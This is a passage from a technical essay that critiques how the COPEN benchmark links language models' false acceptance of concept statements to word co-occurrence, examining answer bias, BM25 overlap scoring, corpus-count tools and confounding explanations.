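| BERT | 78.0% | 55% | 13% | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| RoBERTa | 72.5% | 45% | 14% | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2 | 64.6% | 42% | 19% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| GPT-Neo | 52.5% | 37% | 28% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| BART | 65.9% | 46% | 20% | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| T5 | 58.3% | 35% | 21% | 1.2 | −0.2 |

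BERT and GPT-Neo are almost equally accurate (68.1 and 68.2 per cent) and about equally good at telling true statements from false ones, but BERT accepts far more of the false ones. They differ almost entirely in their criterion, which is how readily they accept a statement. Dong and colleagues found a similar pair when they tested whether models use a software tool only when they should. The two models had nearly the same accuracy, but one rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

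The formulas can also be used to estimate how much of BERT's 55 per cent false-positive rate could come from its leaning towards accepting statements, assuming that the scores of true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width. With the same d′ of 1.0 but no leaning, BERT would accept about 31 per cent of the false statements and reject about 31 per cent of the true ones. Its accuracy would hardly change, at 69 per cent. By this rough estimate, about 24 of the 55 percentage points come from the leaning, and the other 31 from failing to tell true statements from false ones.

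*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) points out that a model needs better training or a better design if it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, but only recalibration if it can tell them apart and expresses its confidence badly. If BERT's only problem were a leaning toward one answer, changing its pre-training text might be a waste of effort.

A leaning affects how many false statements a model accepts, but the co-occurrence hypothesis is about which ones. The evidence for the hypothesis is that false positives become more common as overlap scores rise, which a leaning that was the same for every statement would not by itself explain. The high share of false positives that first led Peng and colleagues to look for a cause is not evidence for co-occurrence.

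### Chain-level scores

A leaning towards one answer can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Peng and colleagues scored the models on 102 chains of concepts, such as horse, mammal and animal. A model passes a chain only if it judges the property correctly for every concept in it. For "raise their young on milk", the right answers are "true" for horses and mammals and "false" for animals in general. Fine-tuned BERT passed 23.2 per cent of the chains, the most of the six base-size models, while people passed 91.2 per cent. Peng and colleagues suggest that BERT may have a better grasp of how narrower concepts inherit properties from broader ones.

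But a model that always answers "true" passes every chain in which all the statements are true. Without any training, BERT, GPT-Neo and T5 each passed 23 of the 102 chains (22.5 per cent), which may be what a constant answer scores. BERT also has the strongest leaning of the six, so its chain score is weak evidence that it understands the hierarchy. A chain with exceptions would be a harder test. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example that animals do not fly, birds do, and ostriches do not. Neither a constant answer nor a simple rule of inheritance gets all three right.

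### How to detect a leaning

The balance of labels in the training set is the first thing to check. If 60 per cent of the training statements were true and a model learned only that proportion, it would give every statement a 60 per cent probability of being true. With the usual cut-off of 50 per cent, it would answer "true" every time. A researcher can count the labels, fine-tune BERT again on equal numbers of true and false statements, and see whether the false-positive rate falls.

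Balanced labels may not be enough, because the test concepts come from other branches of the tree. If the words in statements about animals generally fit together better than those in statements about organisations, BERT could give higher scores to all the animal statements, true or false. Word associations would then be causing the leaning, so the two explanations can overlap.

*LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) shows how a fixed cut-off can mislead. It compared methods of predicting disease from medical records, and the disease was more common among the test patients than in the training data. With the cut-off at 50 per cent, one method beat the baseline on the diabetes data by 0.089 on F1, a common accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers used the training data to choose a cut-off for the baseline.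 For CPJ, a researcher could choose each model's cut-off on the development statements, although these cover the same branches as the training set and the best cut-off for animals may be different. It is safer to report a measure that needs no cut-off, such as the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one.

Comparing statements in pairs, as *COMPS* does, also removes any bias that shifts both scores equally. If BERT scores "Mammals raise their young on milk" and "Reptiles raise their young on milk" too high by the same amount, the excess cancels in the comparison. BERT may accept both statements and still score the one about mammals higher. Peng and colleagues made the false statements from true ones, so many such pairs should be easy to reconstruct.

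With models that answer in words, a researcher can also reverse the question. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models both whether using a tool was a wise choice and whether it was a mistake, so that "no" had opposite meanings. Four models' apparent reluctance to use tools was almost entirely a preference for the word "no". The other twelve were still reluctant after the researchers accounted for this preference.

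Models differ in whether they favour "yes" or "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five newer chat models on questions about English legal texts. Rewording a neutral choice between two options as a yes-or-no question increased the number of answers for the second option, now "no", by 31 to 203 per cent. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when "no" meant agreeing. Repeating the CPJ test on such models could therefore produce fewer false positives simply because they tend to answer "no". Yu and colleagues score the task by accuracy alone, which would not show whether this had happened.

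## Measuring word co-occurrence with BM25 and Wikipedia

To test whether co-occurrence explains which false statements a model accepts, Peng and colleagues measured co-occurrence for each CPJ statement with a search engine. They searched Wikipedia using the statement as the query and took the score of the best-matching document as its overlap score. They then grouped the false statements by overlap score and calculated BERT's false-positive rate in each group.

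Peng and colleagues ran the search with Whoosh, a free Python search library, and scored the documents with BM25, a formula that Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in the 1990s for the Okapi search system. Search engines use BM25 to rank documents for a single query. Peng and colleagues compared its scores across thousands of different queries, which is harder because some queries get high scores whatever the documents contain.

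### The BM25 formula

For a query Q and a document D, the score is a sum over the words w of the query:

score(Q, D) = Σ idf(w) · tf · (k1 + 1) / [tf + k1 · (1 − b + b · L/L_avg)]

Here tf is the number of times w appears in the document, L is the document's length, and L_avg is the average document length. A word that does not appear in the document adds nothing to the score.

The first factor, inverse document frequency (idf), is higher for rarer words. Its simplest version is ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. A word found in half the documents has an idf of 0.7, and a word found in 1% of them has an idf of 4.6.

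The constant k1 limits the effect of repetition. With k1 at 1.2, in a document of average length, one appearance multiplies the idf by 1, three appearances by 1.57 and ten by 1.96. The multiplier stays below 2.2 however often the word appears. The constant b sets how much the formula penalises long documents, which contain more words of every kind. It ranges from 0 to 1, and at 0 length has no effect.

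By default, Whoosh sets k1 to 1.2 and b to 0.75, and calculates idf as ln(N/(n + 1)) + 1. Because of the added 1, even a word found in every document raises the score. These defaults come from a later continuation of the library and may differ slightly from those in the 2016 version that Peng and colleagues cite. Peng and colleagues do not report their settings.

### A worked example

Suppose a collection has a million documents, with "monument" in 20,000 of them and "decoration" in 10,000. A document of average length contains "monument" three times and "decoration" once. With the simple idf,

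monument: ln(50) × (3 × 2.2)/(3 + 1.2) = 3.912 × 1.571 = 6.147

decoration: ln(100) × (1 × 2.2)/(1 + 1.2) = 4.605 × 1 = 4.605

and the score is about 10.75. If the document were four times the average length, the same words would score only 5.8. At half the average length they would score 12.7, so a short article that happens to contain both words can easily be the best match.

Take the statement "Pangolins are used for decoration", and suppose "pangolins" appears in only 100 documents. A document that mentions pangolins once but doesn't mention decoration scores ln(10,000), or about 9.2. That is close to the monument document's score, although no two words of the statement occur together in the pangolin document. The table adds a third document and repeats the calculation with Whoosh's idf, ignoring the word "used".

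| Document of average length | Score with ln(N/n) | Score with Whoosh's idf |
|---|---|---|
| "monument" three times, "decoration" once | 10.75 | 13.3 |
| "pangolins" once, "decoration" never | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| "pangolins" three times, "decoration" never | 14.5 | 16.0 |

The third document scores higher than the monument document and even higher than a document containing "pangolins" and "decoration" once each, which would get 13.8 with the simple idf. A search that accepts partial matches could therefore return a document that doesn't pair the two words instead of one that does.

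### Queries of several words

Whoosh can accept partial matches, depending on how the user sets it up. According to Whoosh's *Parsing user queries*, it joins the words of a query with AND by default, so a document has to contain all of them. The user can choose OR instead, so that any one word is enough. Peng and colleagues do not report which they used, and the instructions on COPEN's code page cover the data, the probing and the fine-tuning but not the search.

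The choice between AND and OR changes what the overlap score means. With AND, every scored document contains all the searched words, so a document cannot score highly by containing only one rare word. But a long statement may match no documents, and a researcher would then have to drop it or give it a score of zero. With OR, nearly every statement gets a score, but a high score does not guarantee that any of the statement's words occur together.

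Under Whoosh's default formula, an OR query can score a document with four appearances of one query word above a document with one appearance of each of two. Whoosh's guide says this would normally happen, but if the two words are equally common and the two documents equally long, it happens only when the documents are more than about 1.9 times the average length. If one word is much rarer than the other, repeating the rare word can produce the higher score in documents of any length. The guide describes an optional bonus for documents that contain more of the query words, which would make the score a better measure of co-occurrence.

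The standard text processor in Whoosh's *analysis module* converts text to lower case and drops common words, including "are", "for" and "not". "Monuments are used for decoration" becomes "monuments", "used" and "decoration". Because "not" is dropped, a sentence that denies this statement matches it as well as one that affirms it. The processor treats "monument" and "monuments" as different words unless the user adds stemming, which reduces words to a common root, as described in Whoosh's *Stemming, variations, and accent folding*.

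### What the overlap score leaves out

The overlap score comes from a single document, so it doesn't measure how many others contain the same words. The score could be just as high if one article paired "monuments" with "decoration" as if ten thousand did. This is a serious gap for a hypothesis about what a model learns from repeated exposure, because ten thousand passages should affect the model much more than one.

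BM25 also ignores where words appear in a document, and counts two words in the same sentence the same as two words at opposite ends of a long article. BERT takes in at most 512 tokens at a time, so words further apart than that never appeared in the same training example, and BERT could not have learned from that article to predict one from the other.

The score also does not depend on what the text asserts, so it cannot separate accidental pairings, like the one in the temple passage, from passages about the uses of monuments. A model could have learned something quite different from the second kind of passage.

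Another problem is that BM25 adds up the scores of individual words, so long statements and statements with rare words tend to have high overlap scores for reasons that have little to do with which words occur together. Suppose a statement has six content words, each found in a tenth of the documents, and a document of average length contains each of them once. With the simple idf, the score is 13.8, well above the 10.75 for "monument" and "decoration", although all six words are common. With Whoosh's idf, the gap is wider, with scores of 19.8 and 13.3.

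One remedy is to divide each score by the highest score the query could get, which is 2.2 times the sum of its idf values. The monument document then gets 57 per cent of its maximum and the document with "pangolins" three times gets 48 per cent, which puts them in the right order. But 48 per cent is still high for a document with no co-occurrence.

The way COPEN makes its false statements also makes co-occurrence harder to measure. "Reptiles raise their young on milk" keeps most of the words of the true statement about mammals. Under OR, its best match could easily be an article about mammals that repeatedly mentions young and milk but never reptiles. The score would then reflect how often people write about raising young on milk, but the hypothesis is about a link between that property and reptiles. A better measure would count only documents that contain both the concept's name and the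 main words of the property.

### Which text each model learned from

The searched text does not exactly match the training text even for BERT, which learned mostly from Wikipedia. The search leaves out the books BERT also trained on, and Wikipedia's editors changed many articles between BERT's training in 2018 and COPEN's publication in 2022. The match is looser for the other five models.

| Model | Pre-training text | Wikipedia's part in it |
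|---|---|---|
| BERT | Wikipedia and books | About three quarters |
| RoBERTa | BERT's text plus much more news and web text | At most a tenth |
| BART | Books and Wikipedia, with news and web text in the larger version | Included |
| GPT-Neo | The Pile, a public mixture of 22 sources | About 8 per cent of documents |
| T5 | C4, a cleaned crawl of the web | Only the pages that the crawl collected |
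| GPT-2 | WebText, web pages that Reddit users had linked to | Removed |

The figure for GPT-Neo comes from *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), which lists 16.9 million Wikipedia documents among the 210.6 million in the Pile's training set. T5 is a special case because its pre-training included several labelled tasks as well as C4, as Peng and colleagues mention.

GPT-2 is the most revealing of the six models. OpenAI reported in 2019, when it released the model, that it had removed Wikipedia pages from the training set, WebText, because many other data sets draw on Wikipedia and the overlap would complicate testing. Yet Peng and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between Wikipedia overlap scores and false positives for BERT and the other models, including GPT-2. GPT-2 could have learned to associate "monuments" with "decoration" from the Wikipedia article on the temple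 only through another page that copied it.

The correlation for GPT-2 could still fit the co-occurrence hypothesis. Words that occur together in Wikipedia generally occur together elsewhere too, so a Wikipedia score may approximate a WebText score. But the overlap score might instead reflect a property of the statements, such as their length or how close they are to being true, that makes any model more likely to accept them. A result that appears even when the searched text is missing from the training text is weaker evidence that particular passages cause particular errors.

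A researcher could compare the two explanations by calculating a second set of scores from text closer to GPT-2's training data. That data, WebText, is not public, but the Pile contains an imitation of it called OpenWebText2, which has 32 million documents. If the new scores predicted GPT-2's false positives better than the Wikipedia scores did, and the Wikipedia scores predicted BERT's better, that would favour co-occurrence in the training text as the explanation. If both sets of scores predicted both models' errors equally well, the choice of corpus would hardly matter, and the statements themselves would be a more likely cause of the errors.

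### Other measures of co-occurrence

BM25 is one of several ways to measure co-occurrence, and its main advantage is that it returns a document a person can read. The table lists the main alternatives and when each is suitable.

| Measure | What gives a high value | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level count | Many sentences contain both words | The corpus is large and the question is whether writers link the words directly |
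| Document-level count | Many documents contain both words | The words seldom share a sentence, or loose association is enough |
| Pointwise mutual information | The words share more passages than chance predicts | Some words are much more common than others |
| Word-vector similarity | The words appear in similar surroundings | The training text is unavailable, or a quick filter will do |
| Best BM25 match | One document has many of the query's words | The aim is to find passages to read |

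The temple passage counts only if the unit is wider than a sentence, but for named entities, narrow and wide units can give similar counts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often pairs such as "France" and "Paris" appeared together in the training text of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They counted both in whole documents and in the fixed-length sequences the model received, which often hold only part of a document. The sequence counts were about 94 per cent of the document counts. BERT's sequences are shorter than OLMo's, so document counts would probably overstate BERT's exposure to such pairs by more.

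Counting is also easier for entities. A text that mentions both France and Paris often says or implies that Paris is the capital, and Merullo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such pairs are a good proxy for stated facts. They left out non-factual relations, such as the one between "pilot" and "man", partly because accurate counts are harder to get. The properties in COPEN are even harder to count, because a writer can say that monuments are ornamental, or that they adorn a square, without using the word "decoration".

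Pointwise mutual information, unlike raw counts, corrects for words that are common everywhere, but it is unreliable for rare words. If "decoration" appears in 5,000 of a million passages and another word appears in only 10, chance predicts 0.05 shared passages, so a single shared passage is 20 times the expected number. The pair would look more strongly associated than two common words that share 80 passages where chance predicts 10. A researcher can guard against this by setting a minimum count.

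#### COPEN's word-vector filter

Peng and colleagues used a different measure, GloVe, for COPEN's similarity task, in which a model has to match Inter Milan, for example, with another football club. GloVe is a 2014 method that gives each word a vector calculated from counts of the words near it. For each question, they sampled five possible right answers and kept the one whose vector was least similar to that of the given entity. They then sampled wrong answers one at a time, keeping every one that was more similar to the given entity than the right answer was, and one in five of the others, until they had 20.

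If half of the sampled wrong answers were more similar than the correct answer, about five in six of those kept would be more similar, and a model that picked the entity with the closest GloVe vector would almost always be wrong.

The same measure could provide a check on the BM25 scores, because the similarity between the vectors for "monuments" and "decoration" does not rise with the length of the statement or depend directly on how rare the words are. But words can have similar vectors without occurring together. "Colour" and "color", for example, seldom appear in the same document, but they can have very similar vectors because they appear near the same words. GloVe's vectors also depend on the text GloVe was trained on, so the problem of using one corpus to explain a model trained on another remains.

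#### Exact counts in the model's own corpus

The most direct approach is to count the words in the model's training text, but this was slow for large corpora when COPEN appeared. Infini-gram, a search engine that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, made it fast by sorting every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. All the places where "monuments" begins are then next to each other in the sorted list. The engine finds the first and the last and subtracts their positions in the list to get the count. This takes about 20 milliseconds, even in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens.

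Counting pairs of words is less exact. infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the guide to the public version, says that a search for two terms joined by AND finds them only when they are within 100 tokens of each other, a limit that users can raise to 1,000. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine estimates the count from a random sample of 50,000 documents. The estimate can be zero for common words that do occur together, such as the guide's example, "birds AND oil". If 500,000 documents contain "monuments" and 5 of them also contain "decoration", a sample of a tenth of the documents misses all 5 about 59 per cent of the time. Users can raise the sample to 500,000 documents, which would include every "monuments" document in this example.

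*Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count how often diagnoses and medical concepts appear together, notes that capital letters and leading spaces change the tokens and therefore the counts. It had to combine several forms of each term, but infini-gram accepts at most four alternatives joined by OR. For a COPEN statement, "monument", "monuments" and their capitalised forms would use all four.

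A related tool, infini-gram mini, covers newer text, including seven crawls of the web from January to July 2025. But its *API Endpoint* counts only single strings. It can show whether the exact phrase "monuments are used for decoration" appears in that text, but not how often the two nouns appear near each other.

OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built on infini-gram, finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It takes about 4.5 seconds to search 4.6 trillion tokens for an answer of about 450 tokens. The Allen Institute has since connected it to the Olmo 3 models, according to an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in November 2025.

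OLMoTrace is a poor fit for COPEN's question. It keeps only the most distinctive matching stretches, one for every 20 tokens, so a statement of eight tokens would yield just one. For "Reptiles raise their young on milk", that stretch might well be "raise their young on milk", taken from pages about mammals. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness when testing OLMoTrace on computer code. Renaming a variable breaks up the matching text, much as swapping a concept does. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was far worse than another method at ranking the true source first.

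OLMoTrace also uses BM25, to rank the documents it finds. It calculates idf from those documents alone, so scores for different answers cannot be compared. In an early test on 98 conversations, a human expert gave the top-ranked documents an average of 1.9 out of 3 for relevance. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a retrieved document as a cause of the model's output.

Better co-occurrence counts are already possible for two of COPEN's six models. Infini-gram has indexes of the Pile, which GPT-Neo was trained on, and of C4, the main source of T5's pre-training text. For each false statement, researchers could count how often the concept and the property appear within 100 tokens of each other in the model's own corpus, then compare those counts with whether the model accepted the statement. GPT-Neo is the better candidate because its pre-training did not include labelled tasks.

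## Relating false positives to overlap scores and checking other explanations

Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuned BERT accepts a larger proportion of the false CPJ statements in groups with higher overlap scores. Their charts for the other models show the same pattern, which they describe as "strong positive correlations". (One sentence in their appendix calls the plotted values false-negative rates, but the caption correctly calls them false-positive rates, since a false statement cannot produce a false negative.) They conclude that conceptual hallucination comes from spurious correlations that models learn in pre-training.

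The charts make co-occurrence a plausible cause of the false positives, but statements with high overlap scores may also have other features that lead BERT to accept them. Peng and colleagues did not test for any of these features.

### What the charts leave out

The text accompanying the charts gives no correlation coefficient, so it is unclear what "strong" means. Suppose BERT accepts 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65 per cent of the statements in five groups of equal size. The rates rise in a straight line, so the correlation between group and rate is 1. But the correlation between group and verdict for individual statements is only 0.14, because BERT accepts some statements and rejects others in every group. The overlap score could therefore predict the acceptance rate for a large group very well but predict individual verdicts poorly.

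Peng and colleagues also do not report group sizes or margins of error. If they split about 2,159 false statements into five equal groups, each rate would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If they used equal ranges of score instead, the top group might be small. A group of 40 statements, for example, would have a margin of 15 points. Fine-tuning adds more variation. BERT's accuracy was 66.8, 68.3 and 69.2 per cent in three training runs, and Peng and colleagues do not say which run or runs the chart uses.

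The most useful addition would be the same chart for true statements. If BERT treats associated words as a sign of truth, it should also accept more of the true statements when their scores are high. If high-scoring statements are just harder to judge, BERT should make more mistakes on both true and false statements, which means accepting fewer of the true ones. If the pattern comes from how Peng and colleagues swapped concepts, there is no reason to expect it in the true statements, which contain no swaps.

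*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) applies a similar grouping method to models that generate answers, sorting factual questions by how often the named entities in the question and answer occur together. When the entities co-occurred more often, the models reported higher confidence and repeated the same answer more consistently over ten attempts, even when it was wrong. Hallucination detection methods also performed worse, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most co-occurrence. These results concern entities, and they are hard to interpret for the same reason as before, because entities that often occur together also tend to be related in other ways.

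### Fine-tuning may teach the cue

COPEN's fine-tuning data may teach BERT to associate a high overlap score with the label "true", because the words in its swapped statements probably co-occur less often than those in the true ones. In that case, pre-training may have supplied the word associations, but BERT would have learned to treat them as evidence of truth during fine-tuning. A BERT fine-tuned on different false statements might not make the same errors.

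Research on named entities shows that tuning can add biases of this kind. In *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave BERT prompts such as "The native language of ... is ..." with both the person and the language hidden. Nothing in that prompt points to French rather than English, so any preference between them is a bias. They used entropy to measure how evenly BERT spread its scores over its top ten answers, with a maximum of about 2.3 when all ten scores are equal. The average over 41 relations was 2.077 with hand-written prompts. It was lower, meaning more bias, with three methods that tune the prompt on example facts (2.002 for Prefix-tuning, 1.901 for AutoPrompt and 1.754 for P-tuning).

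Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias is more severe at the tuning stage than at the pre-training stage, but on a rough comparison, their figures support this for only one of three tuning methods. With hand-written prompts, which involve no tuning, the entropy is already 0.23 below the maximum. P-tuning lowers it by a further 0.32, AutoPrompt by 0.18 and Prefix-tuning by 0.08.

Their next experiment is more convincing because it changes the tuning data. They removed examples of the two most common answers until each was as frequent as the third, then repeated P-tuning. The entropy rose from 1.754 to 1.924, so the unbalanced examples had caused part of the bias. Accuracy fell slightly, from 49.4 to 48.8 per cent.

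All three methods leave BERT's parameters unchanged, whereas COPEN's fine-tuning adjusts all of them. *UniArk* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) included full fine-tuning in a similar comparison, with mixed results. With the subject hidden, a model should almost never give the right answer. The untuned model did so 5.2 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned one 13.1 per cent, so fine-tuning had taught it which answers were likely in general. But the correlation between the model's rankings with and without the subject fell from 0.322 to 0.228 after fine-tuning, so its ordinary answers seem to have depended less on guesses made without the subject.

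One test of the fine-tuning explanation is to remove pre-training. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, reset BERT's parameters to random values and then trained it on facts from Wikidata. This model still predicted some new facts correctly, and because it had learned nothing from Wikipedia, those predictions must have come from the training facts. A simple classifier based on word counts was right 24.6 per cent of the time. It had learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. At least one of this classifier and the partly or fully reset versions of BERT could predict 10,546 of the 34,039 test facts, or 31 per cent.

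A researcher could train a reset BERT on COPEN's 3,274 training statements in the same way. If its false-positive rate also rose with the overlap score, associations from pre-training could not be the reason. Peng and colleagues took the test concepts from separate branches of their tree, so a reset BERT would have little chance to learn about them, and its rate would probably stay flat. A flat rate would show that the pattern depends on pre-training, but fine-tuning might still have taught BERT to use what it had learned in pre-training.

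A researcher could check that by choosing false training statements with the same range of overlap scores as the true ones, so that the score no longer predicts the label, and fine-tuning an ordinary BERT on both. If the false-positive rate on the test set still rose with the score, BERT could not have learned to rely on overlap from a difference in scores between the true and false training statements.

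### Models that nobody has fine-tuned

Another approach is to study models that give verdicts without fine-tuning. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA-65B, PaLM-540B and GPT-3.5 whether one statement, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pre-trained, and all three models learned the task from four worked examples in the prompt.

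McKenna and colleagues replaced the predicate in each premise with a random one, so the hypothesis almost never followed and nearly every "yes" was a false positive. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They separately asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and counted it as "attested" if the model answered "true". LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to accept an attested hypothesis as an unattested one. The ratio was 2.0 for PaLM and 2.2 for GPT-3.5.

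A similar error could come from supervised training, when a model learns from quirks in the labelled examples to judge the hypothesis alone. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this bias and the attestation bias have similar effects but different origins, since the attestation bias comes from pre-training. The results for LLaMA and PaLM show that a model can make this kind of false positive without fine-tuning.

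McKenna and colleagues' results are weaker evidence for co-occurrence. They did not search the training text, so "attested" means only that the model classified the hypothesis as true. A model might accept "George Bush is a politician from Texas" because it learned the fact, which is different from accepting a falsehood because its words appeared near each other. A model biased toward answering "yes" to certain kinds of statement would also tend to accept them in both tests.

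Another of their experiments reduces this second worry. They replaced the named entities with random ones of the same type, which does not affect whether the hypothesis follows. "India exports tons of rice", for instance, became "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies". GPT-3.5 correctly accepted 92.3 per cent of the valid inferences with the original names, 66.5 per cent with rare names and 55.3 per cent with common ones. The other two models' scores also fell, and fell further with common names. The models must have been relying on what they had learned about particular combinations of names, because familiar names on their own made them accept fewer inferences.

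### Similar swaps may sound more plausible

A false CPJ statement may be easy to accept because the new concept resembles the old one. "Reptiles raise their young on milk" is false, but it is more plausible than "Bridges raise their young on milk" because reptiles have young. The reptile statement will probably also have a higher overlap score, because an article about how mammals feed their young is more likely to mention reptiles than bridges. Similarity could therefore raise both the score and the false-positive rate, even if the shared articles had no effect on BERT.

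*COMPS* showed that models make more mistakes when the wrong concept resembles the right one. Misra and colleagues chose the similar concepts by position in a hierarchy, by number of shared properties and by the similarity of the concepts' GloVe vectors, which reflects co-occurrence. For "has striped patterns", which is true of zebras, these methods picked a horse, a deer and a giraffe. The models' accuracy was about the same with all three methods. Among the 22 models, the best score on similar concepts (76 per cent) was only slightly above the worst score on random ones (71 per cent).

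These results cannot distinguish the effect of similarity from that of co-occurrence, because the three methods probably select many of the same kinds of concept. Horses and zebras, for example, are close in the hierarchy, share many properties and appear in the same texts.

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, came closer to separating them by using invented properties. They asked four chat models questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" "Daxable" should appear rarely or never in the training text, so the models could hardly have learned to associate it with corgis. The right answer is "yes" if the second concept is a type of the first, and "no" otherwise.

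Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models gave "yes" a higher probability when the two concepts were more similar. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.42 when they measured similarity with vectors learned from text, and 0.59 to 0.68 when they used people's judgments of which things are alike. By the second measure, a bee is more like a bird than a penguin is. The researchers report that similarity explains many of the models' false positives and false negatives.

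Part of the correlation comes from correct answers, since the members of a category usually resemble it. For COPEN, it is fairer to compare only non-members, where every "yes" is a mistake. Similar non-members did get a higher average probability of "yes" than dissimilar ones, but the average was above 50 per cent for only one of the four models, and only with the measure based on people's judgments. Similarity made wrong answers more likely, but usually not more likely than right ones. Fine-tuned BERT tends to answer "true", so even a small effect of similarity could change more of its answers.

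#### A worked example of confounding

Suppose BERT accepts 60 per cent of false statements with similar swaps and 30 per cent of those with dissimilar swaps, whatever their overlap scores. Suppose also that similar swaps make up 80 per cent of a high-score group and 20 per cent of a low-score group. With 100 statements in each group, the results would be as follows.

| | High-score group | Low-score group |
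|---|---|---|
| Similar swaps accepted | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Dissimilar swaps accepted | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All false statements accepted | 54 of 100 (54%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

The false-positive rate is 18 percentage points higher in the high-score group, although the score has no effect on any verdict. A chart of the totals would look like evidence that co-occurrence causes false positives. Analyzing similar and dissimilar swaps separately makes the difference disappear.

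Co-occurrence could also have a real effect on top of this. If a high score raised acceptance by 5 points for both kinds of swap and a low score reduced it by 5, the two groups would have rates of 59 and 31 per cent. The 28-point gap would overstate the real effect of 10 points. Peng and colleagues' chart is consistent with either situation, or with one that has no confounding.

Peng and colleagues could check this with their existing data. Each false statement began as a true one about a different concept, and both concepts are in COPEN's tree of 446 concepts. The number of steps between them in the tree is a simple measure of similarity, so the researchers could plot the false-positive rate against the overlap score separately for near and distant swaps.

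Distance in the tree is a better measure here than word-vector similarity. Models may learn that reptiles and mammals are alike partly because texts mention them together, and GloVe vectors reflect the same co-occurrence. Holding vector similarity constant could therefore remove some of the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

### Word association in *COMPS*

Other experiments in *COMPS*, which are about concepts rather than entities, give the co-occurrence hypothesis some support. Misra and colleagues first gave the 22 models pairs of passages that introduced a made-up animal, such as "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" and the same passage with "penguin" in place of "robin". The models preferred the right passage 68.9 per cent of the time, but they could have done so just by associating "robin" with "fly".

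To make that impossible, Misra and colleagues mentioned both birds in each version of a new passage, in which a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin. The correct version concludes that the wug can fly, and the incorrect one that the dax can. Both contain "robin", "penguin" and "fly", so a model has to identify which made-up animal is the robin. Average accuracy fell to 47.2 per cent, no better than guessing. It was 59.2 per cent when the sentence about the irrelevant bird came first.

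The drop suggests that much of the models' earlier success came from word associations, but it does not show where those associations came from. Sentence order also mattered a great deal, especially for the larger models that predict text from left to right, so some errors may come from a tendency to favour whichever animal the passage mentioned last.

### Long statements and rare words

BM25's bias towards long statements and rare words would explain the charts only if length or rarity also made BERT more likely to accept a false statement.

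Length could plausibly matter, because a long false statement resembles a true one more closely than a short one does. Swapping the concept in "Birds have feathers" changes one word out of three. In a twelve-word statement, the other eleven words come from a sentence that someone wrote about a real property, and BERT may accept the false version for that reason. Nobody seems to have tested this on the CPJ statements.

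*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests whether models invent information about concepts that do not exist, suggests that unfamiliar wording instead makes them slightly less likely to do so. Models invented information more often when a language model assigned the concept's name a higher probability (a correlation of 0.19) and when the name was closer to that of a real concept (0.21). They did so less often when the name contained a surprising sequence of words (−0.20). All three correlations are weak.

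McKenna and colleagues also found an effect of word frequency. When they replaced names with labels such as "location X", to stop the models from relying on known facts, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to make a false positive if the hypothesis (the statement to be judged) used more common wording than the premise. If BERT behaves similarly, rare words in false CPJ statements would raise the overlap score but lower the false-positive rate, making the rise in Peng and colleagues' charts smaller.

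A researcher can check for both effects by calculating a second overlap score from the property alone. For "Reptiles raise their young on milk", the query would be "raise their young on milk". If the co-occurrence hypothesis is right, the full score should predict BERT's verdicts better than this partial score, because it also reflects the link between the concept and the property. If the partial score did just as well, the pattern in the charts would depend little on which concept the statement is about.

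It is even better to compare false statements that differ only in the concept, such as "Reptiles raise their young on milk" and "Insects raise their young on milk". They have the same length and the same property, so neither can explain why BERT accepts one and rejects the other. The test set has somewhat fewer false statements than true ones, so most properties probably appear in only one false statement. Researchers would have to create more by pairing each property with several concepts, and pay annotators to check the labels.

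### Some "false" statements may be true

If many documents link a concept to a property, the concept may really have the property. Statements with high overlap scores are therefore the most likely to be wrongly labeled false. BERT would be right to accept a mislabeled statement, but Peng and colleagues would count it as a false positive.

In their own example, Peng and colleagues count "monuments are used for decoration" as a false statement, but at least one collection of common-sense knowledge contains this claim. ConceptNet's *en monument* page lists "decoration" among a monument's uses, along with remembering and commemorating. ConceptNet is not a reliable authority, though, since the same list includes "adopting a model".

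Swapping produces doubtful labels in other data sets too. In the copy of *COMPS* on Hugging Face, one pair has "a catapult was used in medieval warfare" as the right statement and "a club was used in medieval warfare" as the wrong one. McKenna and colleagues checked the inferences they had tried to make invalid and found that 9.6 per cent were valid and another 3.8 per cent were unclear.

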